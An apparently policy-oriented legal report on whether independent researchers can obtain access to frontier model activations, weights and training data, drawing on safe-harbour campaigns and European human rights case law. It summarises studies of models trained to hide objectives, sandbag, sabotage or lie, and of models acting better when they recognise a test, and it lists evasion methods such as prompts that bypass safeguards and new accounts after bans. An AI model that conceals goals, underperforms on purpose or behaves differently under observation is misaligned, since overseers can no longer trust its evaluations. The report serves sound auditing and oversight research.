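# A legal basis for independent safety researchers to access frontier model internals

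## What are model internals, and what does a right of access mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance trails the state of the art by no more than about a year. The companies behind the strongest of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep them closed. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, but the model itself stays on those servers. Outside safety researchers see only what customers see, unless a developer gives them more access. Whether the law could require a developer to do so depends on what the researchers want to examine and what kind of legal claim they would need.

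### What lies behind the outputs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer and can also alter it.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, the text it is given. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width. Each layer of the model then changes the list in turn. Unlike the weights, activations differ with every prompt, and the company normally discards them once the model has answered.

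A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight, or in each number in the input, would change a chosen result, such as the probability of a particular answer. Developers use gradients to train models, and testers use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training. They matter to safety researchers because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out, a bad tendency can appear midway through training and leave no visible trace in the released version.

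This report uses "internals" broadly to include training data, even though the data is not literally inside the model, because researchers studying why a model behaves as it does often need to examine what it was trained on. Training data includes the large body of text used in the first phase of training, as well as the sample conversations, ratings of answers, and automatically graded tasks that developers use in later phases to shape the model's behavior.

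### Degrees of access

Software testers have long classified access, from black-box to white-box, by how much of a system's internals the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies this scheme to AI and adds two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
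| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Attacks guided by those signals |
| De facto white-box | Runs any analysis on the model indirectly, cannot copy the weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) |
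| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or the method, designing better tests |

The last row is not part of the scale formed by the other four, because a researcher could hold every weight of a model and know nothing about its training data. Sources also disagree about what white-box access includes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure, while Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box access. Under both definitions, white-box access normally excludes the training data, so a statute that promised researchers only "white-box access" would probably not give them that data.

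Chain-of-thought is the written working that some models produce before an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as black-box because it is text that the model outputs, even though it can look like a view of the inside. The paper reports that outside evaluators often get no deeper access.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to study whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Commenters told NTIA that assessing the damage from malign use of an advanced model could require much more access.

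### Who is asking, and who decides

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) defines an external researcher as one who does not work in-house for a developer and who works on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public interest mission. This includes academics and non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and can include journalists who investigate AI systems. EU law often limits the term to people attached to a research organisation, which the paper notes may exclude those whose employer also does advocacy. The broader definition is more useful here because human rights law groups the press, campaigning organisations and academics together as public watchdogs, bodies that inform the public on matters of public interest.

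A regulator acts for the state and has powers under statute. A paid auditor works under a contract with the company it examines, which often pays for the audit, and sees what the contract allows. An independent researcher has neither statute nor contract to rely on. The distinction is not always clear in practice. METR, a non-profit with its own research programme, has also worked inside AI companies at their invitation.

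Researchers currently get deep access by invitation from developers. Most outside assessments use public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer grants more, it typically does so through a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Harrington and Vermeulen, who interviewed researchers and compared six developers, called the developers gatekeepers, free to favour projects that suit their priorities or pose less of a commercial threat.

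Some restrictions on access have eased. Charnock and colleagues describe two pilots in 2026 in which evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and report that both chief executives later promised to host more such work. But such a promise is only consent given in advance, and a company can suspend the access it has granted. Anthropic paused external safety testing in early September 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

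### Three legal positions

People who speak of "legal access" to AI models may mean any of three things.

A right of access can mean a right to be given information. The company owes the researcher a duty to provide it, and if the company refuses, the researcher can ask a regulator or a court to enforce that duty. The EU has created something similar in a neighbouring field with the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines.

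Another is the state's power to demand information. This power applies between a government and a company, and the researcher is not a party to it. Harrington and Vermeulen recount that, after an executive order of October 2023, the White House used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety test results with the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Even while it was in force, it gave outside researchers no right to the results. Such a power helps them only if the statute also requires the government to publish what it receives or pass it on.

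Under the remaining position, a company promises not to sue, or a prosecutor promises not to charge, a researcher who examines a system by means they already have. This protection differs from a right of access because nobody has to show the researcher anything. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the best-known campaign by AI researchers for legal change asked for this kind of protection.

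### The safe harbour proposal

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to elicit harmful output from a model, which is what many safety testers are employed to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as a result, companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. Other researchers delayed their work, shared findings only with a few contacts, or chose less sensitive subjects.

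Two American statutes add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Some of the same researchers wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the risk was not far-fetched, because OpenAI had already tried to get the New York Times's lawsuit against it dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

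Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the accounts of people doing such research. To distinguish researchers from malicious users, companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for account holders, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. The proposal took its definition of good faith from the Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting security researchers, and extended it from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour in an AI system. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

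OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the proposal's authors, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a petition for an exemption from section 1201. Industry had objected at the hearing, and 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI* quotes Morgan Reed of the App Association, a lobbying group, as saying that a tester who does not contact the company first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office decided on a more technical ground. It concluded that the usual testing methods do not circumvent a lock in the statute's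 sense, so researchers needed no exemption for them. These methods include prompts that get a model past its safeguards, new accounts opened after a ban, and ways around query limits. The decision helped people who test models through prompts, but it did not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and breaking encryption for AI research other than security research probably remains unlawful.

Since then the idea has gained endorsements but little legal force. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took it up. In autumn 2025 HackerOne (2025), a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, told the White House science office that no action had yet extended legal protection to wider research on AI trustworthiness. HackerOne (2026) then launched a standard text for companies to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. The next three-yearly round of section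 1201 exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for first comments on ten proposed classes of exemption.

Even if the campaign won everything it asked for, researchers would still have no access to a closed model's activations. Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for released models, which researchers reach through ordinary accounts, but the activations stay on the company's servers. A researcher would have to break in to get them without the company's help, and no safe harbour on offer clearly covers that. The HackerOne text applies only to the systems of the company that adopts it, and it lists "exfiltration of sensitive data" among the things that may fall outside good faith. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the limit, noting that rigorous testing requires deep access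 to a model, which proprietary systems rarely provide.

### A request to test

A hypothetical case makes the legal routes easier to compare. A university group writes to a company that runs a closed frontier model. The group has no contract with the company and receives no money from it. It asks for the model's activations on 10,000 prompts that the group will supply. It also asks for the data the company used to train the model for honesty, which includes the example conversations, ratings and graded tasks meant to discourage false statements. The group hopes to learn whether the activations separate true statements from false ones in cases where the model's answers do not.

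The group wants what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to one part of the training, which is much less than full white-box access. It does not ask for the weights, and its request would not let it run the model itself.

The size of the request is easy to work out. Assume 500 tokens a prompt, a hidden width of 12,288 (that of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020) and 2 bytes for each number:

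- 10,000 prompts × 500 tokens = 5 million tokens
- 5 million tokens × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 123 GB for one layer
- 123 GB × 100 layers ≈ 12.3 TB for the whole model

This counts one list of numbers per token per layer. Calculations within each layer produce more numbers, and a group that also wanted those would need several times the space. Even so, one layer's activations fit on a laptop, and those from all hundred layers fit on one large hard drive. The amount of data would be a weak reason to refuse, and the group could reduce it by asking for only the few layers it cares about most.

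The training data already exists in files that the company could presumably find, but the activations do not exist until the company runs the prompts and saves numbers it would otherwise discard. A law that opens existing records might therefore cover the data but not the activations, while a law that lets outsiders commission tests might cover the activations but not the data. Providing access to the data is no easier, though, because it may contain personal information and other people's copyrighted work, and it exposes the company's training methods in readable form. Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers withheld their training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

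## What do internals show that outside testing misses?

A researcher has a stronger claim to a company's confidential material if the research question can't be answered without it. If the university group could use ordinary prompts to find out when the model states falsehoods, the company could fairly tell the group to open an account instead. Whether a study needs internals is partly an empirical question, and several teams have run relevant experiments since 2025.

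Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box testing can establish that a model behaves in a certain way, but techniques that look inside may also show why, which gives more confidence in a claim that the model is safe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published the same year, treated black-box access as a necessary minimum. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, have since measured how much an audit improves with each level of deeper access, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace that access.

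### What each step inward adds

Goyal and colleagues simulate an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. They vary three resources:

- Access starts with the model's answer alone, then adds its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one by one, beginning with the layer nearest the output.
- Data is the number of queries the auditor can make.
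- Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

The researchers trained probes for every combination of access, data and compute, 64 times each with different random seeds, and then looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where a combination with little access performs as well as one with a lot, an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or compute.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries, up to 100, cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

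Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In this task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Detection was measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it made. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost, so a substituted input leaves a mismatch there. With access to all of these, the auditor still averaged only about 0.69.

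The remaining task is close to what the university group wants to do. Goyal and colleagues studied four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), using about 5,000 transcripts from each. In the transcripts, the models judged statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right.

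The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts to learn from, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. More transcripts could nearly replace access to hidden layers, since 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave a score of 0.90, while 100 with one layer gave 0.92. One layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98. That result is the group's better argument for access, because a company could use the small difference between 0.90 and 0.92 to call the activations a convenience.

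The diminishing returns give the group a reason to ask for less, since one layer might hold most of the signal. But writing a single layer into a legal standard would be risky because the models differed. On Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the results, and more data could make up for missing layers. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

More seriously, the probes did poorly on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Even with every layer and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. They did no better than chance (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral) at detecting when a model chose a different answer in harmful circumstances from the one it gave in neutral ones. Training on more transcripts made the average score on new lies slightly worse, and more access also lowered the score for some kinds of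 lie. The authors suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. A frontier model that states a falsehood to an ordinary user has usually not been instructed to lie, so the group could receive everything it asked for and still fail to build a reliable lie detector.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran one with four human teams in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company prepared the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training.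 It then taught the model to exploit 47 of those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover the motive behind these odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective they were looking for. Those three had the model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which did not find it, had only API access, the connection through which customers' software reaches a model. The sample is small, and because the successful teams had both weights and data, the result doesn't show how much each helped.

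Automated versions of the game suggest that much of the success came from access to the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Those figures may be inflated because the researchers also used the game while developing the agent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. One of the interpretability tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that a person can label. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it helped only when trained on the planted documents, and they worried that it might be a complicated way of searching the data.

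Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a tool that needs no such documents. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with the tool won 12% to 15% of games without seeing the training data, while an auditor without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. But the tool is built from copies of the model under audit. A researcher who received only a file of activations could not build it in this way, so its success supports giving researchers access to weights, or at least the right to have the company train such a tool.

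An open replication found similar results for black-box methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to hide the same objective. They tried two methods that had drawn hints from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The first made the model write the user's next message, and the second had it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. Both yielded almost nothing from the Llama model. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did contain a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. But the team ran no new auditing game and could not tell whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

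Access to internals does not guarantee success. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. The auditing team, three or four people, received five models and had to say which ones were sandbagging:

- In 160 person-hours, with prompts, transcripts and probes on the activations, the team classified one model of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models.
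- In a further 80 person-hours, now with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model, but harmless quirks such as double negatives set off false alarms. Training was more useful, since a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

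AuditBench weakens the case for access to internals even more. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and had an AI investigator examine them with different tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue as raw text. No tool that reads or alters activations did as well. Such tools helped with some models, but they lowered the success rate by three to four points on average with the models that had stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than problems that arise more diffusely. The best black-box tools also relied on functions that an ordinary chat window lacks, so a researcher might need the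 company's cooperation even for those.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural testing relies on a model acting the same way under test as it would in use. If the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the tester may record perfect conduct and learn little about what the model will do for customers. More tests of the same sort would not help, since the model may recognise those too.

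Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment from a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the chain-of-thought of the model o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning this way, although the experiment did not require access to the model's activations.

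Reading a model's chain-of-thought won't reveal that it suspects it is being tested if the model leaves that suspicion out. Anthropic used its text-producing tool to look for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. It found signs of suspicion on 16% of trials in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. It found them in less than 1% of real use by customers who had agreed to share their data.

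Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more natural, and rose when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being in a test. The percentages are still useful only for comparisons, because the researchers sampled 50 words or word pieces from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one showed suspicion. A different sample size would have given different percentages. The tool also invents details, and Anthropic tries to confirm its readings by other means.

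*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested how well AI predictors could forecast whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors that could consult one of three activation-reading tools, including the natural language autoencoder, did no better than a predictor that only read the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the prompt's features and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone able to query the model could have found the answer by running the changed prompt. The paper still treats the tools as useful evidence about internal states, but regards causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

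Apollo Research concludes more firmly that outside evaluators should receive activations, raw chain-of-thought, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for the leading developers. It also proposes that outsiders get the equivalent of any access a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it. That proposal would still be useful in a legal dispute, because a company that reads activations to check its own models would have some trouble arguing that activations are irrelevant to safety.

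### Access and assurance

Auditors also need deeper access when they cannot trust what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Access to models and training | Time and cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with chain-of-thought and output probabilities | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
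| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; parts of the training data; samples of training logs | Months; $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, data and hardware, with short-notice visits | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the system's designers |

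They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged the two higher levels not yet feasible. Even AAL-1 gives an auditor more access than a customer gets, including the ability to turn safety filters on and off.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and they describe audits of whole companies, including staff interviews and internal records. The university group's narrower request, for activations and a portion of the training data, resembles the technical part of AAL-2.

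### Which questions need which access

Researchers can answer some important questions without internals or training data. They can test whether rewording a prompt changes an answer by running both versions, and they can also detect fairness gaps and open misconduct. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher who read transcripts from an automated tester sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated tester alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, so the audit still needed a person to read the transcripts.

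Researchers need activations to study things a model's output may not reveal, such as an unstated suspicion that it is being tested, or a lie that reads like an honest mistake. Activations also help researchers check that a company has passed on the model's real response.

Researchers can do work that changes the model only if they have the weights or a company is willing to run their code on them. Such work includes fine-tuning to bring out a hidden ability and building a tool that translates activations into text.

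Researchers need training data to find out where a behaviour came from. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw from its activations that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The cause was in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the matching responses in the original language. Apollo Research has suggested that outsiders could review sensitive training material of this kind and report only their conclusions.

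The university group therefore has a stronger case for getting the activations than the honesty data. It needs the activations to run its experiment. It could do without the honesty data, but the result would be harder to interpret, because the group would need to know which kinds of falsehood the company had trained against in order to test the model on others.

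## Does a watchdog's right to information reach a private AI company?

The university group can make a good case that its research needs the model's activations, but that alone doesn't oblige the company to hand them over. Human rights law is a natural place to look for such a duty, because it already gives public watchdogs, including academics, a claim to some information. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, has developed this claim the furthest. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". The words "by public authority" cause most of the difficulty for anyone who wants information from a company.

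### From refusal to a limited right

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects a freedom to "seek" and receive information. *The Right of Access to 'Reliable' Information Under Article 10 ECHR* (Pentney, 2024) recounts that earlier drafts of Article 10 also included the word "seek", but the drafters removed it. For almost twenty years the Court gave full effect to that omission. Torsten Leander lost a job in Sweden because the authorities considered him a security risk, and he asked to see the file. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the Court held that Article 10 stops a government from blocking information that others are willing to share with a person, but did not oblige the government to give Leander any information itself.

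The Court began to shift in 2006, in a case about documents on a Czech nuclear power plant, and went further in *Társaság a Szabadságjogokért v. Hungary* (2009). The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union had been refused access to a complaint about drug offences that a member of parliament had lodged with the Constitutional Court. The Court found a violation, treating the organisation as a social watchdog with a role like that of the press and comparing the refusal to the "censorial power of an information monopoly". The state held the monopoly in that case, though AI researchers may want to apply the phrase to private developers, since only the developer can produce a closed model's activations.

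The leading judgment is *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). A human rights organisation suspected that Hungarian police kept appointing the same lawyers as public defenders, and that this harmed defendants. It asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of cases each had received. Seventeen departments complied and five more did so after a court challenge, but two refused, and the Hungarian courts upheld their refusal. The British government intervened before the European Court of Human Rights to argue that judges should not create a "European freedom of information law" that the states had never agreed to.

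By 15 votes to 2, the Court ruled for the organisation. It kept the rule that Article 10 gives nobody a general right to information held by the state. But it held that a duty to disclose can arise where a court has already ordered disclosure, or where access is "instrumental" to the applicant's own freedom of expression. To decide whether it is, the Court looks at four criteria:

- The purpose of the request. The applicant must want the information in order to inform others, and must actually need it for that.
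- The nature of the information. It must generally meet a public-interest test.
- The role of the applicant. It matters a good deal whether the applicant is acting as a public watchdog.
- Whether the information is "ready and available", so that the authority does not have to go and collect it.

The two dissenting judges thought the majority had overruled *Leander* while claiming to clarify it. Media Defence's *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information* criticised the ruling from the other side, for stopping short of the free-standing right that other international bodies had recognised. Media Defence had intervened in the case, so it was not a neutral observer, but its criticism identifies a real limit. An ordinary freedom of information law usually lets anyone request a document without giving a reason, whereas under the Strasbourg ruling the right depends partly on why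 the person wants the information.

### The university group's request under the four criteria

Even if a state laboratory had built the model, so that Article 10 clearly applied, the group would still have to meet each criterion.

The group's purpose is to publish what it finds about the model's honesty, and research meant for publication counts as a step towards public debate. The group should state that purpose in its first letter. *Evolution of the Court's jurisprudence on access to information under Article 10* (Benkó, 2026), an overview for a Council of Europe committee, describes a German journalist who wanted files on the death of a former state premier. He relied on his role as a watchdog and on the public interest, but lost because he had not told the German courts why he needed to see the files themselves. In a case against Azerbaijan, the Court added that an applicant cannot explain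 the purpose for the first time in Strasbourg.

The case law is less clear on how badly the group must need the activations. In *Studio Monitori v. Georgia* (2020), journalists lost partly because they had managed to continue their investigation without the criminal case material they had requested. In *Šeks v. Croatia* (2022), the Court gave little weight to whether classified papers were crucial to the applicant's book about the creation of the Croatian state. It was enough that he wanted to give his readers a full account. The group would cite *Šeks*, while a company's lawyers would cite *Studio Monitori* together with the finding by Goyal and colleagues that extra transcripts can nearly replace access to a hidden layer.

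The nature of the information is probably the easiest criterion to satisfy. The Court defines public interest broadly to include matters that affect citizens' well-being or cause considerable controversy. The material need not be readable by the public. The Court has accepted requests for original documents for historical research and for technical findings about underground heat. Commercial subjects can also qualify. In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), the Court repeated its view that companies knowingly expose themselves to close scrutiny and that their conduct can be a matter of public concern.

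On the applicant's role, *Magyar Helsinki* expressly extends a high level of protection to academic researchers. Voorhoof (2017), in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary*, counted academics among those who gained from the ruling. An earlier case, *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), concerned access to research data. Two researchers wanted to check a Swedish professor's studies of children with attention disorders, and the Swedish courts ordered the University of Gothenburg to let them see his material. The professor refused and the courts convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, partly because a ruling in his favour would have interfered with the other researchers' right to receive the information. A dispute over honesty data would be fairly similar, except that the university was a public authority and Swedish law already gave the researchers access.

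Standing as a watchdog also depends on the group's experience in the subject of its request. Benkó mentions a Ukrainian organisation, whose work concerned the media, that asked for the academic opinions behind a constitutional ruling and failed to show any experience in constitutional matters. A general digital rights organisation might have the same trouble when asking about model internals, though a group that had published on the internal workings of language models would not.

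The group's request only partly meets the requirement that information be ready and available, because the honesty data already exists but the activations do not. In *Bubon v. Russia* (2017), a legal researcher asked the Russian authorities for figures on prostitution and related offences, broken down by offender characteristics such as sex, age and nationality. Police data cards recorded those details, but the official statistics did not include them. The Court found no interference with his rights because the figures did not exist in the form he wanted, and he had asked the authorities to process information for him rather than to give him the cards.

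A language model's weights are like the cards, since they sit on the company's servers and contain what is needed, while its activations are like the figures that somebody would have to compute. The group could respond that its request involves less work. The Court said that Article 10 imposes no duty to collect information "particularly when" considerable work is involved, and the Russian authorities would have had to go through cards largely by hand. Running 5 million tokens through a model that already serves customers takes little human effort, though an engineer might have to write code to save the activations. But the Court's main reason was that the information did not exist, and the activations don't exist either.

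The group could avoid the problem by asking for the weights, which are plainly ready and available. But a criterion meant to spare an authority work would then lead researchers to request the item whose release could do the most damage. The request would pass the fourth criterion and then very likely fail when the Court considered whether the refusal was justified.

A smaller difficulty with the honesty data is that the group may have to prove it exists. A Polish organisation asked for six months of records of everyone who had entered and left the Constitutional Court building. That part of its claim failed because no law required anyone to keep such a logbook and nobody could verify that there was one. Published descriptions of how a company trained its model would therefore be useful evidence that the data exists.

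### When the Court accepts a refusal

An applicant who satisfies all four criteria has shown only that the refusal interfered with freedom of expression, and the state can still justify the refusal on grounds that include national security, the rights of others and the protection of information received in confidence. In April 2026 the Court decided a case that Dutch broadcasters and a newspaper had brought over the downing of flight MH17. *Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the authorities had identified 255 relevant documents and at first withheld 79. The journalists met the criteria but lost, because the Court accepted that publishing the minutes of crisis meetings could make ministers less frank and harm foreign relations. It also gave weight to Dutch judges having read the unredacted documents, and held that a journalist's appeal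 to openness as a general principle does not oblige a state to publish.

The Court sometimes rules against states that withhold information on security grounds. In *Khaghaghutyan Yerkkhosutyun v. Armenia* (2025), it ruled against Armenia, whose authorities had cited security when refusing to tell an organisation about deaths in the armed forces over twenty years. In *Suprun and Others v. Russia* (2024), it upheld the complaints of historians whom the Russian security service had let into an archive but forbidden to copy or photograph documents, reasoning that copies allow a more faithful account of the historical record. A researcher allowed to view training data at a laboratory but not to take any away could use the same argument. However, an AI developer could easily name a legitimate aim for such a restriction, which the Russian restriction lacked.

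One line of cases covers more than outright refusals. In *Association Burestop 55 and Others v. France* (2021), environmental groups challenged information from ANDRA, the French agency for radioactive waste, which had a legal duty to inform the public. ANDRA had reported that the geothermal resource at a planned burial site was low. The groups said this was wrong, which mattered because a richer resource might lead a future generation to drill into the waste. The Court held for the first time that giving insincere, inaccurate or insufficient information under such a duty amounts to refusing it, and that people must have a remedy that lets them check the information's content and quality. The Court found no violation, because a French appeal court had heard the groups' arguments in full. Pentney welcomes the principle but calls its application disappointing.

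This reasoning could become useful as legislatures start to require AI developers to publish safety information. If a developer had to report on its model's honesty, researchers could argue that the report is of little use unless somebody can check it, and activations would be good evidence. But ANDRA was a public agency, and the Court required a fair hearing about the published findings without giving the environmental groups a right to the agency's raw measurements.

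### The company is not the state

The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10* page lists the cases that the Court selects for its guide to the case law. Of the fifty most recent in early November 2026, only three concern a refused request for information. In all three, a public body held the information and state authorities refused the request.

The Convention binds states, so the group cannot bring a complaint against OpenAI or Google in Strasbourg. It would first have to sue the company in its own country's courts and lose, and then complain that the state had failed to protect its rights. A further problem is that most leading developers have their headquarters and much of their computing equipment in the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. A European government can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but a duty to obtain data from a server in Texas would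 be much more demanding. A claim about a laboratory in London or Paris would be simpler.

The group could also ask the state for information it already holds about the model. If a government testing institute had recorded activations, or a regulator had collected training data, the four criteria would apply to that material as usual, subject to the company's confidentiality claims. The institute might hold no such material, and *Bubon* suggests that it would not have to create any. The group needs a different argument to obtain information that only the company holds.

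### The state's duties between private parties

The most promising argument starts from the rule that a state can violate the Convention by failing to stop one private party from interfering with another's freedom. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), a landlord had evicted an Iraqi family because they would not take down a satellite dish. The Court held that Sweden had failed to protect their freedom to receive information, although no public authority had objected to the dish. So Article 10 has some effect between private parties, including on the right to receive information.

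In *Boronyák*, the Court applied the idea to commercial secrecy. A production company had hired an actor for a television series commissioned by a state media fund. He later told a news site what he had been paid, and the company enforced a secrecy clause that cost him about €26,000. The Court examined whether the Hungarian courts had protected his freedom of expression against the company, and concluded that they had balanced the two sides properly. One reason was that the public could get the information another way. The fund was subject to freedom of information law, and the same news site had already used that law to obtain the production costs.

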